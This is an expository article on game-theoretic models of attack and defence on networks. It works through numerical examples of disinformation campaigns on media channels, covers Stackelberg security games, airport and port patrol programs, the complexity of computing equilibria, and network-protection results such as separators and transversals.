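# Game-theoretic models of attackers, defenders and users in networks, applied to political and social behaviour

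## Players, networks and equilibrium

Game-theoretic models of attacks on networks describe a conflict in which one party tries to damage, capture or mislead part of a network while others try to prevent it. Computer scientists, engineers and economists built many of them to study computer viruses, airport patrols and pipelines. The same mathematics applies to networks of people, such as voters who get their news through particular channels, legislators who watch how their colleagues vote, or social media users who pass stories on to their followers. The attacker may then be a foreign government running a disinformation campaign or a lobby trying to sway a committee, and the damage is a changed vote or a false belief.

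Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It matters here because attackers, unlike natural hazards, adapt to defences. An attacker who sees guards at one port can go to another, so a defender who plans only from last year's attacks may guard the wrong place.

### Who plays, and on what

The *attacker* is the player who gains by damaging, capturing or misleading parts of the network. One or more *defenders* spend limited resources to prevent or repair that damage. *Users* are the people in the network, whose behaviour the attacker wants to change. In the simplest models, users make no choices. For example, a voter who hears a false story on an unprotected channel believes it, and the modeller counts how many voters do. In richer models, users decide whether to check a story or share it, which makes them players too.

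*Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) describes a game as a set of players, a set of strategies open to each player, and a payoff for each player, equal to the benefit of an outcome minus its cost. Each player tries to maximize its payoff. An attacker's payoff might be the number of voters misled minus the price of the advertisements. Budgets limit the strategies available. For example, a fact-checking group with staff for ten stories a day cannot check fifty.

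The *network* is a set of nodes (people, sites, channels) joined by links that carry damage or influence. Its shape determines how much losing one node matters. In *Conflict and Networks*, Dziubiński, Goyal and Vigier (2015) measure this by splitting a network into components, groups of nodes that can reach one another along links. They give each component a value that rises faster than its size, for instance the square of the size, and add the values up. Nine people in a row, each linked to the next, form one component worth 81. If the attacker removes the person at one end, the remaining eight form a component worth 64. Removing the person in the middle leaves two groups of four, worth 16 each, for a total of 32. In a star, where eight people are linked only to a ninth at the centre, losing the centre leaves eight isolated people and a total of 8. Political models usually count votes or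 opinions instead of connections, but a well-placed person matters in them too, because influence also travels along links.

### Where interests diverge

In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) gives the example of patrols on a metro that relies on passengers to buy tickets. The transit agency gains the fine that a caught fare evader pays and loses the fare that an uncaught one saves. In a *general-sum game*, the players' interests can differ without being exactly opposed. A platform funded by advertising may lose very little from a false story that gains the attacker a great deal.

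Interests can diverge between attacker and defender, among the defenders, and between the users and everyone else. Attacker and defender are in conflict by definition, though their interests need not be completely opposed. Defenders can also be at odds with one another. Dziubiński and colleagues describe a variant of their game in which a designer builds the network but each node chooses its own defence, as individual computer users do. A node that pays in full for its protection, while its neighbours share the benefit, has a reason to spend too little. Two platforms that carry the same rumour are in a similar position.

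Users have their own goals. Someone who shares an entertaining story without checking it is not trying to help the attacker, but does not want to spend time helping the defender either. Manshaei and colleagues distinguish malicious players, who gain from harming others, from selfish players, who only want to do well themselves. Most users are selfish in this mild sense, so a model that gives them the attacker's or the defender's payoff will predict their behaviour poorly.

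### A zero-sum game with two channels

Suppose channel A reaches 600 persuadable voters and channel B reaches 300. The attacker can run a false story on one channel, and the defender can fully protect one. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. An attack wins over every persuadable voter on the channel if it is unprotected and none if it is protected. The defender loses the voters that the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

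| Voters the defender loses | Attacker uses A | Attacker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender protects A | 0 | 300 |
| Defender protects B | 600 | 0 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other players choose. If the defender protects A, the attacker's best response is to attack B. The defender's best response is then to protect B, but the attacker then does better by attacking A, and the defender goes back to protecting A. For any pair of fixed choices, one player would do better by switching.

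The way out is a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let the defender protect A with probability *p*. An attack on A succeeds only when the defender is at B, so it gains 600(1 − *p*) voters on average, and an attack on B gains 300*p*. The attacker will take the larger of the two, so the defender should make that larger number as small as possible. Raising *p* lowers the first and raises the second, which means the best point is where they meet:

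600(1 − *p*) = 300*p*, so *p* = 2/3, and each side of the equation equals 200.

The attacker reasons the same way. If the attack falls on A with probability *q*, a defender at A loses 300(1 − *q*) voters on average and a defender at B loses 600*q*. These are equal at *q* = 1/3, where the loss is again 200. The four cells of the table give the same average. With probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, the defender is at A and the attacker at B, and the defender loses 300 voters. With probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, the defender is at B and the attacker at A, and the defender loses 600. In the other two cells they are in the same place and the defender loses nobody. The average loss is therefore 133⅓ + 66⅔ = 200.

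This pair of mixed strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* because each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one such equilibrium if players may randomise.

A player who always makes the same choice does worse against an opponent who anticipates it. A defender who always protects A loses the 300 voters on B, and one who always protects B loses the 600 on A. An attacker who always uses the same channel gains nothing, because the defender protects that channel. Randomising with the wrong odds is a milder form of the same mistake. A defender who tosses a fair coin between the channels loses 300 voters on average to an attacker who always uses A. A defender who protects A nine times in ten loses 270 on average to an attacker who always uses B.

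The attacker goes to the smaller channel two times out of three because the defender is usually at the larger one. If the channels reach *a* and *b* voters, the defender protects A with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), the attacker uses A with probability *b*/(*a* + *b*), and the average loss is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This assumes that both players know the audience figures. If B reaches 400 voters but the defender still plans for 300, the attacker can gain about 267 there on average, compared with 240 if the defender had the right number.

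### When one side moves first

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, anticipating that the other, the follower, will observe it and play a best response. If the leader randomizes, the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome. An attacker may learn that A is protected two days in three without knowing whether it is protected today. In a two-player zero-sum game, the order of moves does not affect the payoffs, so the defender above can announce the 2/3 probability and still have an expected loss of 200.

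In general-sum games, by contrast, the defender can gain by committing publicly to a strategy. The example becomes general-sum if the attacker counts each voter on B double, perhaps because they live in a district that will decide the election, while the defender counts all voters alike. In the Nash equilibrium the defender now protects each channel half the time, because this leaves the attacker indifferent between them, and still loses 200 voters on average. If the defender instead commits publicly to protecting A 51 percent of the time, B becomes the slightly better target for the attacker, and the defender loses on average only 51 percent of B's 300 voters, or 153. Commitment helps because the defender can steer the attacker towards the target whose loss matters less to the defender. Xu warns that this holds only if the attacker watches the defender. Where defenders keep their plans secret,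 Nash equilibrium is the more suitable concept.

### What a computer can and cannot find

With two channels, one line of algebra gives the equilibrium. Algorithmic game theory studies whether any procedure can find an equilibrium of a large game in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" normally means polynomial time, in which the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Two-player zero-sum games are relatively easy to solve. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, trace this to John von Neumann's work of 1928. Linear programming, a method for finding the best value under linear constraints, solves such games in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. But that table can be very large. If a defender can protect any 10 of 100 accounts, the table needs a row for each of about 17 trillion possible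 sets.

Modellers avoid this problem by using *coverage*, the probability that a given target is protected. If the attacker strikes one target, and payoffs depend only on which target it is and whether it was protected, then expected payoffs depend on 100 coverage numbers rather than the 17 trillion probabilities behind them. Every efficient method that *Additive Security Games* (2022) reviews uses this simplification. The remaining difficulty is determining which coverage numbers a real allocation can produce. Xu proved that a polynomial-time method for the zero-sum game exists exactly when one exists for the defender's best-response problem, which is to find the permitted set of nodes with the greatest total weight, given a weight on each node. If the defender can protect any ten accounts, the best set is the ten with the greatest weights. If each moderator watches a whole group of communities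 and the groups overlap, choosing the moderators' assignments is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard.

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a huge family of problems whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, slow to find. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of such problems are equivalent, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, so NP-hardness is strong evidence of difficulty but not proof.

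Every finite general-sum game has a Nash equilibrium, so the task of finding one does not fit the label "NP-complete", which is used for hard yes-or-no questions. Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD largely for this task. It contains search problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist for the same kind of reason as equilibria. Chen, Deng and Teng proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with only two players. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), describes the task as "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be", given that a solution always exists.

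Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps less than one might hope. In an approximate equilibrium each player could still gain a little by switching, and the size of that "little" is the error. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players is an error of about 0.31, which Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, reached after fifteen years in which the record had stood at about 0.34 and a short spell at one third. On a scale of 600 voters that is an error of about 186, nearly the whole equilibrium loss in the two-channel game. (That particular game is zero-sum and easy. The comparison only shows how loose the guarantee is.)

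Approximate Nash equilibria become harder to compute as the number of players grows. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that for any error smaller than the entire payoff range, there is some number of players at which no polynomial-time method can guarantee an equilibrium within that error. The result assumes that a basic PPAD problem takes roughly exponential time. In 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude reported refutations of a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported speedups are too small to directly contradict the PPAD version.

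Anagnostides and colleagues studied games between two teams whose members share a payoff but cannot coordinate their random choices, as when two platforms face two propaganda outlets and none of them share plans. Even though the teams' interests are completely opposed, finding a Nash equilibrium with two players on each side is as hard as in general-sum games.

An equilibrium prediction about politics is more credible when someone has computed the equilibrium for the network in question than when it rests on the existence theorem alone. If no efficient procedure finds the equilibrium, it is hard to see how voters or campaign managers would reach it. Aaronson makes a version of this point, arguing that anyone who thinks it relevant that equilibria exist should also think it relevant that they are hard to find. However, hardness results concern the worst games of a given kind, and a particular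 legislature or media market may be nothing like the worst. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that modern software often solves practical cases of NP-complete problems, or comes close.

### Two lines of descent

The models come from two lines of research, one in the economics of security and the other in sociology. In the early 2000s, researchers in the economics of security argued that systems often fail because the people able to protect them are not the people who suffer. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal modelled this in 2003 as a game of *interdependent security*, in which one party's safety depends on whether others protect themselves. Security games, in which a defender commits to random patrols, developed alongside this work and have been used at Los Angeles airport, by the US Coast Guard and to schedule air marshals. In sociology, Mark Granovetter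 imagined in 1978 a crowd of 100 people, each of whom joins a riot once enough others have. One person will riot alone, the next needs one other to have joined, the next two, and so on up to 99, so everybody ends up rioting. If the person who needs one companion is replaced by somebody who needs two, only one person riots. Granovetter's crowd has no attacker or defender, but a threshold of this kind can be read as a best response to what others do. Linear influence games, which researchers later used to predict votes, formalize this idea by having each person act when the weighted sum of others' actions passes a personal threshold.

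## How a defender who moves first chooses what to protect

In a *Stackelberg security game*, the leader is a defender with more places to guard than guards, and the follower is an attacker. The places are called *targets*. The first applications were airports and ports, but targets can also be television channels, social media accounts or electoral districts.

### Four payoffs for each target

For each target the modeller writes down four numbers: what the defender and the attacker each receive if an attack there meets protection, and what each receives if it does not. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, use these figures for one target:

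| Payoff from an attack on the target | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

If the target's coverage is *c*, the expected payoff from an attack on it is 5*c* − 20(1 − *c*) for the defender and −10*c* + 30(1 − *c*) for the attacker. At a coverage of one half, these payoffs are −7.5 and 10. At three quarters, the attacker's expected payoff is zero, so an attacker who can choose not to attack gains nothing by attacking.

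The model places few restrictions on the payoffs. Protecting a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker if that target is attacked, but one side's gains need not equal the other's losses. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that they are not equal in the systems police forces use. For example, an attacker may value a target for propaganda or avoid one because the attack would be expensive, and the defender may care about neither. The simplification behind coverage is that only the attacked target and its protection matter, so the model cannot represent a false story that starts on one channel and spreads to another. That requires the models of spreading damage in the next section.

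The defender first chooses coverage for every target. If each team can guard any one target, the coverage numbers can add up to at most the number of teams. The attacker learns these numbers, works out the expected payoff of striking each target, and picks the target with the highest. Often several targets tie for highest, and Kiekintveld and colleagues call this group the *attack set*. The usual solution, the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that the attacker strikes the target in the attack set that is best for the defender.

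### Two channels and an attacker with different priorities

In the earlier example, one team can protect either channel A or channel B, and the defender would lose 600 voters to a false story on A or 300 to one on B. This time the attacker values success on A at 300 and on B at 600. A blocked attack is worth zero to both sides.

Choosing the best coverage is difficult because a tiny change may send the attack from one channel to another, making the defender's loss jump. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to get round this by solving one linear program for each target. Each program finds the coverage that is best for the defender among all those that make its target the attacker's best choice. Some programs may have no solution, because no coverage would make the attacker choose that target. The defender compares the solutions to the rest and uses the best one. *Computing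 Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2012) explains that this works because some target must be the attacker's best choice under the optimal defence, so one of the programs must find that defence.

With two channels, the programs are short enough to solve by hand. Let *p* be the coverage of A, so B has coverage 1 − *p*. An attack on A is worth 300(1 − *p*) to the attacker, and an attack on B is worth 600*p*.

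- Suppose the attack falls on A. This requires 300(1 − *p*) ≥ 600*p*, so *p* can be at most 1/3. The defender loses 600(1 − *p*), which is smallest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 400.
- Suppose the attack falls on B. Now *p* must be at least 1/3. The defender loses 300*p*, which is again smallest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 100.

The second program gives the better result. The defender protects A one day in three and B two days in three, the attacker attacks B, and the defender loses 100 voters on average.

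If the two sides choose at the same time, the defender's coverage of A is still 1/3, because that leaves the attacker indifferent between the channels. But the attacker must now randomise too, and again uses A with probability 1/3, as in the zero-sum game. The average loss is 200. Publicly committing to the same coverage therefore halves the loss.

A defender who treats the attacker as a pure enemy, gaining exactly what the defender loses, would protect A two thirds of the time, as in the zero-sum version of the game. The actual attacker then has an expected gain of 100 on A and 400 on B, so it attacks B, and the defender's expected loss is 200 voters. The advantage of this plan is that the expected loss is 200 whichever channel the attacker picks, so a wrong guess about the attacker cannot increase it. However, a defender who understood the attacker could have saved 100 of those voters.

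### What the tie-breaking rule assumes

At a coverage of exactly 1/3 on A, both channels are worth 200 to the attacker, but the defender loses 100 if the attacker chooses B and 400 if the attacker chooses A. The defender can avoid depending on that choice by raising coverage of A to 34 percent. An attack on A is then worth 198 to the attacker and one on B is worth 204, so the attacker strictly prefers B, and the defender loses 102. In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) give this as the reason it is harmless to assume that ties are broken in the defender's favour when there is one defender. The assumption fails with several defenders, since a choice that favours one may hurt another.

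If the attacker instead breaks ties against the defender, the game may have no solution. In the example, the defender would want coverage as close as possible to 1/3 but still above it, and for any such level, a slightly lower one would be better.

The slight adjustment is harmless in theory, but it assumes the attacker can estimate coverage very precisely. Someone who watched the channels once a day would need about six years to bring the standard error down to one percentage point, and so could not reliably tell 34 percent from 33. A defender facing such an attacker should leave a wider margin. At 40 percent, the attacker's expected gains are 180 on A and 240 on B, a gap much easier to notice, and the defender's loss is still only 120.

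### When the order of moves does not change the coverage

In the example, the defender's coverage was the same under commitment as under simultaneous play. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of security games, any coverage that is optimal for a defender who commits is also an equilibrium coverage when nobody commits. The result applies when the attacker strikes one target and a team able to protect a group of targets can also protect only part of it.

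The proof compares both cases with the coverage that makes the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible, which is 200 in the example. Suppose a committed defender left the attacker more than that minimum. The minimising coverage would protect every target in the attack set more heavily, so the defender could switch to it and then reduce the protection on those targets until they again gave the attacker equal payoffs, just above the minimum. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, but all of them would be better protected than before, so the defender would be better off. The original commitment therefore cannot have been optimal. The proof needs teams that can do less than their full round so that the defender can reduce protection in this way.

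For simultaneous play, Korzhyk and colleagues make the game zero-sum by replacing the defender's payoffs with the attacker's payoffs reversed in sign. They show that the defender's equilibrium coverage is the same in both games, even though the attacker's probabilities differ. In the example, the zero-sum game has stakes of 300 on A and 600 on B, and the defender covers A with probability 1/3. The defender who planned for a pure enemy also solved a zero-sum game, but mistakenly based it on the defender's own payoffs instead of the attacker's.

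When a security game with one attack has several equilibria, the two sides need not coordinate on which one to play, because any equilibrium strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the attacker.

The equivalence can fail when patrol routes are fixed. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with four targets and one patrol, which must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The defender would much rather face an attack on target 1 than on target 2, and the attacker has no interest in 3 and 4. A defender who commits sends the patrol to the first pair only half the time. This keeps target 1 attractive enough that the attacker chooses it, and the defender's payoff is 9.5. Without commitment, the defender gains nothing by patrolling targets that nobody will attack, so the patrol always covers the first pair. The attacker then prefers target 2, and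 the defender's payoff is −2.

Several simultaneous attacks can break it as well. In another of their games, one target is so sensitive that the defender loses 11 from an attack there if it is unprotected and 10 if it is protected. Protection barely reduces the loss from an attack, but an attacker who sees it may go elsewhere. With one team against two attacks on three targets, a defender who commits to visible coverage puts two thirds of it on the sensitive target and loses 5 in total, while a defender whose coverage nobody sees puts none there and loses 12.5.

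To find out how often this matters, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With one attack and fixed routes, the committed strategy was not an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6 percent of games, and these cases disappeared as the number of available routes grew. With two or three attacks, they were common. A propaganda outlet that can place stories on many channels at once is closer to an attacker with several attacks, so a defender facing one has more need to know whether it is watching.

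### Storing coverage instead of schedules

Coverage numbers keep the linear programs small, but they are useful only if a real schedule can produce them. Kiekintveld and colleagues, who developed this compact form for security games, showed that when each team can guard any single target, every set of coverage numbers between 0 and 1 that adds up to the number of teams can be produced by some random schedule. Two teams can give four channels half coverage each by guarding the first two on a random half of the days and the other two on the rest. This can fail when teams must follow fixed routes. If the only routes cover targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, no schedule gives targets 1 and 3 half coverage each while leaving target 2 uncovered.

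If protection always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, a still simpler procedure, which Kiekintveld and colleagues call ORIGAMI, works without linear programs. For example, we can add a third channel, C, worth 150 to the attacker, to the first two.

1. Start with the target the attacker values most, which is B at 600, and raise its coverage until it is worth no more than the next one. Bringing B down to A's 300 takes a coverage of 1/2.
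2. Raise the coverage of both together so that they stay equally attractive. The team's time runs out when both are worth 200, with coverage of 2/3 on B and 1/3 on A.
3. Stop. Bringing A and B down to C's 150 would take one and a quarter teams, so C never enters the attack set and gets no protection.

These steps don't use the defender's own losses, which matter only at the end, in deciding which member of the attack set the defender would rather see attacked. C would get no protection even if a false story there lost the defender 1,000 voters, because the attacker has better targets. The coverage is therefore robust to errors about the defender's priorities but very sensitive to errors about the attacker's.

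On a 2009 machine, the best earlier general method ran out of memory at around 20 targets. The version based on coverage numbers and a single optimisation solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 teams in about 13 minutes. A list of all assignments for such a game would have had roughly 10⁶⁰ entries. ORIGAMI took seconds, and in one trial it solved a game with a million targets and 10,000 teams in an hour and a half. Games with complicated routes remained difficult. In *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games*, Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues (2017) reported that methods still could not satisfactorily schedule US air marshals or airport passenger screening at the scale the agencies needed. Both problems are NP-hard.

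### Patrols at an airport and in a port

The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and to send dog teams round the terminals. Jain, Tsai and colleagues, who built ARMOR, found that the old checkpoint schedules were less random than they looked (*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, 2010). No checkpoint ever appeared in the same place two days running, so an observer who saw one on a road knew that the road would have none the next day.

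Checkpoints detected 30 drug-related offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the fifteen months before the program began. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the number of checkpoints also varied. Drug offences are also a poor proxy for the attacks the program was meant to deter, which were too rare to count. The attacker in the game has studied the police schedule, but someone driving to the airport with drugs probably has not.

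Nobody ran a controlled trial of the new schedules. Jain and colleagues explain that a trial would have meant alternating between old and new schedules for six months or a year while travel, the economy and the number of would-be attackers stayed constant. An attacker who watched the schedules keep changing would also behave differently from one who watched a single stable policy. The researchers instead ran simulations with the airport's own game models, in which three dog teams on the computed schedule gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams sent to terminals with equal probability gave −1.47. Weighting targets by value therefore helps the defender more than doubling the number of dog teams, provided that the payoffs are right and the attacker responds as the model assumes. The simulation cannot test either condition, because it uses the same payoffs and the same kind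 of attacker as the program that produced the schedule.

The evidence from ports has similar limits. The U.S. Coast Guard tested a program called PROTECT in Boston and reports that it removed the patterns in earlier patrol schedules and increased patrols around the most valuable sites. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, compared the program's schedules with those written by people and had a team of mock attackers assess them. The program allows for attackers who choose imperfectly, and in simulations this made it more robust to uncertainty than a version that assumed perfect choice. These results are evidence about the quality of the schedules, but no one can observe whether the schedules prevented an attack.

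### Attackers who do not watch and payoffs that are guesses

An attacker may not know the defender's strategy. Watching takes time and money, and some protection, such as Korzhyk and colleagues' example of undercover officers, is hard to see at all. Where their equivalence result applies, the defender can use the committed coverage without knowing whether anyone is watching, because it is also the right coverage for simultaneous play. In the two-channel game, the defender loses 100 if the attacker watches and 200 if the attacker does not. This argument assumes that an attacker who does not watch still plays the equilibrium. If the attacker chose A every time, the defender would lose 400. For games outside the result, Korzhyk and colleagues propose, as a starting point, a model in which the attacker observes the strategy with some known probability.

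In politics, some defenders' coverage is much easier to observe than others'. A propagandist can post a hundred versions of a story and count how many a platform removes, which is easier than watching an airport. A fact-checking group's internal priorities are harder to measure this way.

A more serious weakness is that the defender has to guess the attacker's payoffs. In simultaneous play, each side needs to know the other's payoffs. When the defender commits first, an attacker who sees the coverage no longer needs to know the defender's payoffs, but the defender still needs to know the attacker's, and a small error can lead to a large loss. Suppose that the defender in the two-channel game sets coverage at 34 percent on A, but the attacker values B at 500 instead of 600. An attack on A is then worth 198 to the attacker and one on B only 170, so the attacker chooses A and the defender loses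 396 voters instead of 102.

A *robust* strategy guards against this by accepting a slightly worse best case to limit the loss in other cases. At 40 percent coverage of A, the attacker still chooses B as long as they value it at more than 450, and the defender loses 120. The extreme version is 2/3 coverage of A, where the defender loses 200 against any attacker.

A *Bayesian* version represents the uncertainty with several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. Suppose the attacker may be either the one in the example or a pure enemy who gains 600 on A and 300 on B. If the chance of a pure enemy is 10 percent, the defender should keep the coverage of A at 1/3, for an expected loss of 130. If the chance is above one in three, the defender should raise the coverage of A to 2/3.

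Bayesian games are harder to solve because each type of attacker may strike a different target, and the defender must consider every combination of responses. With 100 targets and five types, there are ten billion combinations. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard and that no efficient method can guarantee a good approximation unless P equals NP. The defender also needs to know how likely each type is. *Optimal Strategies in Security Games*, a patent application on these methods, lists the lack of this information as an obstacle to using Bayesian games in practice.

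In practice, someone has to estimate the payoffs. For the air marshals' program, Jain and colleagues found that rating every flight separately would have taken 10,284 entries for one week. They instead asked for ratings of general attributes, which the program combined into payoffs, and this cut the number of entries to 114. This method makes the estimates consistent and easy to revise, but no more accurate than the judgements behind them.

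A defender may also be wrong to assume that there is an attacker. Letchford and Vorobeychik point out that accidental failures are far more common than deliberate ones, and they include both in the linear programs, weighted by the probability that a failure is an attack. In the two-channel game, suppose that some false stories are honest mistakes, equally likely to appear on either channel. The defender should still protect A one day in three if more than a third of false stories are deliberate, but should protect the larger channel every day if fewer are.

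## Attack and defence when damage spreads along links

The defender in the previous section could judge each target separately, because a successful attack on one left the others unharmed. On a network, losing one node can cut others off or expose them to the same attack. The value of protecting a node depends on its position in the network and on which other nodes are protected, so a list of single-node payoffs cannot fully describe the game.

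### What protecting the hub of a star is worth

This example uses the nine-person star from the first section, with one hub and eight others (the leaves). A connected group of *x* people is again worth *x*², the number of pairs who can reach each other, counting both directions and each person's access to themselves. The defender chooses whom to protect, and the attacker sees this and removes one unprotected person.

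If the hub is unprotected, the attacker removes it and the value falls from 81 to 8. If the hub is protected, the attacker's best option is to remove a leaf, which leaves a group of eight worth 64. Protecting the hub is therefore worth 64 − 8 = 56. Protecting a leaf instead is worth nothing, because the attacker still removes the hub.

Once the hub is safe, protecting up to seven leaves adds nothing either, since the attacker takes one of the rest. Protecting all eight saves the last 17 points. If protection has a fixed price per person, the defender should protect everyone when the price is below 17/8, or about 2.1, only the hub when it is between 2.1 and 56, and nobody when it is above 56.

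### Separators and transversals

Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *How do you defend a network?*, solve this problem for any network. The defender moves first and pays a fixed cost for each node it protects. The attacker sees which nodes are protected, then removes as many of the others as it likes, also at a fixed cost each. Attacks always succeed against unprotected nodes and always fail against protected ones. As before, each component's value rises faster than its size, and the network's value is the sum of its components' values. The defender maximises this sum minus its protection costs, while the attacker minimises the sum plus its attack costs.

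The attacker's costs change what protection is worth. Removing one person from a group of *x* without splitting it lowers its value by 2*x* − 1, so an attacker facing a protected hub keeps removing leaves until the next one is no longer worth the cost. In the nine-person star:

| Cost of removing one person | Value left if the hub is unprotected | Value left if the hub is protected | Gain from protecting the hub |
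|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| 40 | 8 | 81 | 73 |
| 16 | 8 | 64 | 56 |
| 10 | 8 | 25 | 17 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | −4 |

In the last row, protecting the hub does harm because the attacker then removes seven leaves instead. If the hub is unprotected, the attacker removes only the hub, since the people left isolated are not worth removing. Dziubiński and Goyal call deliberately exposing such a node a "queen sacrifice", after the chess move.

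Their general result uses two ideas from graph theory. A *separator* is a set of nodes whose removal splits the network into more pieces. A *transversal* of a collection of separators is a set of nodes that includes at least one node from each. Protecting one node in a separator is enough to block it, so protecting a transversal blocks every separator in the collection.

In the star, the hub alone is a separator. If two people share the hub's role, each linked to the other and to all seven remaining people, the attacker must remove both to split the network, and the defender can prevent this by protecting either one. In a row of nine people, removing any of the seven inner people splits the row, so a defender who wants to prevent every split must protect all seven.

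Dziubiński and Goyal prove that an optimal attack removes a separator, removes nodes to shrink the remaining groups without splitting them, or does both. If removing a node costs more than the value lost when the whole network shrinks by one (17 in the star), the attacker either removes a separator or does nothing. The defender then never needs to protect more nodes than the smallest transversal of the separators worth attacking. If removing a node costs less than that, the defender protects either every node or a set in which each node blocks a separator that the others don't. No choice in between is optimal because value rises faster than size, so if protecting one node merely to keep a group large is worthwhile, protecting the next is even more so.

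These results make some natural rules of thumb unreliable:

- **Protecting the best-connected node.** In one of their examples, a node with nine links beats a node with five on every standard measure of centrality they compute. The optimal attack and the optimal defence both concern the node with five, whose removal breaks the network apart.
- **Adding links for safety.** In a twelve-node example, adding one link means that the defender has to protect two nodes instead of one. If protection costs 50 per node, the defender's payoff falls from 51 to 44. If every possible link is present, however, the attacker gives up and the payoff is 144.

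The assumption that protection never fails matters more than the order of moves. With simultaneous moves, Dziubiński and Goyal find that separators and transversals still describe the best choices, though the players may have to randomise. But if the chance of holding a node depends on the resources each side commits there, the defender may want to protect several members of the same separator.

### How hard it is to find the best attack

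Finding the right separator in a large network can be very hard. Gutowski, Junosza-Szaniawski and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling Network Resilience*, study a related zero-sum game. The defender places a limited number of controllers on nodes, the attacker removes a limited number of nodes, and a node survives if it can still reach a controller. The best defence against a known attack is easy to find, because the defender only has to put a controller in each of the largest connected groups that remain. Finding the best attack against a known defence is NP-complete.

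Their proof shows that anyone who could always find the best attack could also find large groups of mutual friends. It uses a network with one node for each person and one for each friendship. The person nodes hold controllers and are all linked to one another, while each friendship node is linked only to the two friends. An attacker who removes 300 of the person nodes cuts off the friendship nodes that link only to those 300, and cuts off the most if all 300 people are friends with one another.

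A defender who moves first faces an even harder problem, because just checking a proposed defence requires solving the attacker's problem. However, Gutowski and colleagues give efficient methods for some networks, including those close to trees.

Other rules make the problem easier. *The Price of Defense* (Mavronicolas, Michael and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find an equilibrium in polynomial time when the defender guards one link and catches every attacker at either end. However, in a network of 100 nodes, this defender catches at most 2 percent of the attackers on average.

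### Choosing the network as well as the defence

Dziubiński and colleagues describe a 2014 model by Goyal and Vigier in which a defender designs a network and chooses how to defend it. Attack resources that capture a node move on to its neighbours. At each defended node the two sides fight, with odds that depend on how much each has there, and the loser's resources are destroyed. Among large connected networks, a star with all the defence on its hub is optimal or very nearly optimal for the defender, although it concentrates the risk at the hub.

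If the attacker has as many resources as the defender, every fight is even, and the star survives almost whole with probability 1/2. In a network with two linked hubs, each with half the leaves and half the defence, both hubs survive the first round with probability 1/4 and both fall with probability 1/4. Otherwise one falls, and the attackers who took it go on to attack the other, which again survives half the time. So everything survives with probability 1/4, half the network with probability 1/4, and nothing with probability 1/2. If value is the square of size, the two hubs preserve about 5/16 of the original value on average, compared with 1/2 for the star.

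### An attacker who has to travel

In *Attack and interception in networks*, Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta (2023) have the attacker start at one point of the network and choose both a target and a route to it, whereas in the models so far the attacker can strike any node directly. Their main example is the bomb that entered the airline system in Malta, passed through Frankfurt and London, and destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Any defender along the route may intercept the attack, but if it succeeds, only the target suffers.

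Each target has a value between 0 and 1, which the attacker gains and the target loses. Intercepting attacks with probability *x* reduces a defender's payoff by *x*²/2. Everyone chooses at the same time, and each defender cares only about attacks aimed at itself.

Suppose that port 1 is worth 0.25, port 2 is worth 0.80, and the attacker can reach port 2 only through port 1. The attacker randomises between them, so both must give the same expected payoff. Every attack faces port 1's checks, so port 2's own checks must reduce its value to the attacker to 0.25. If port 2 intercepts with probability *x*, then 0.80(1 − *x*) = 0.25, which gives *x* = 0.6875. A defender's best interception probability equals the port's value times the probability that the attacker targets that port and reaches it. Together, these conditions imply that the attacker aims at port 2 about 88 percent of the time, port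 1 intercepts only about 3 percent of attacks, and the attacker's expected payoff is 0.2428.

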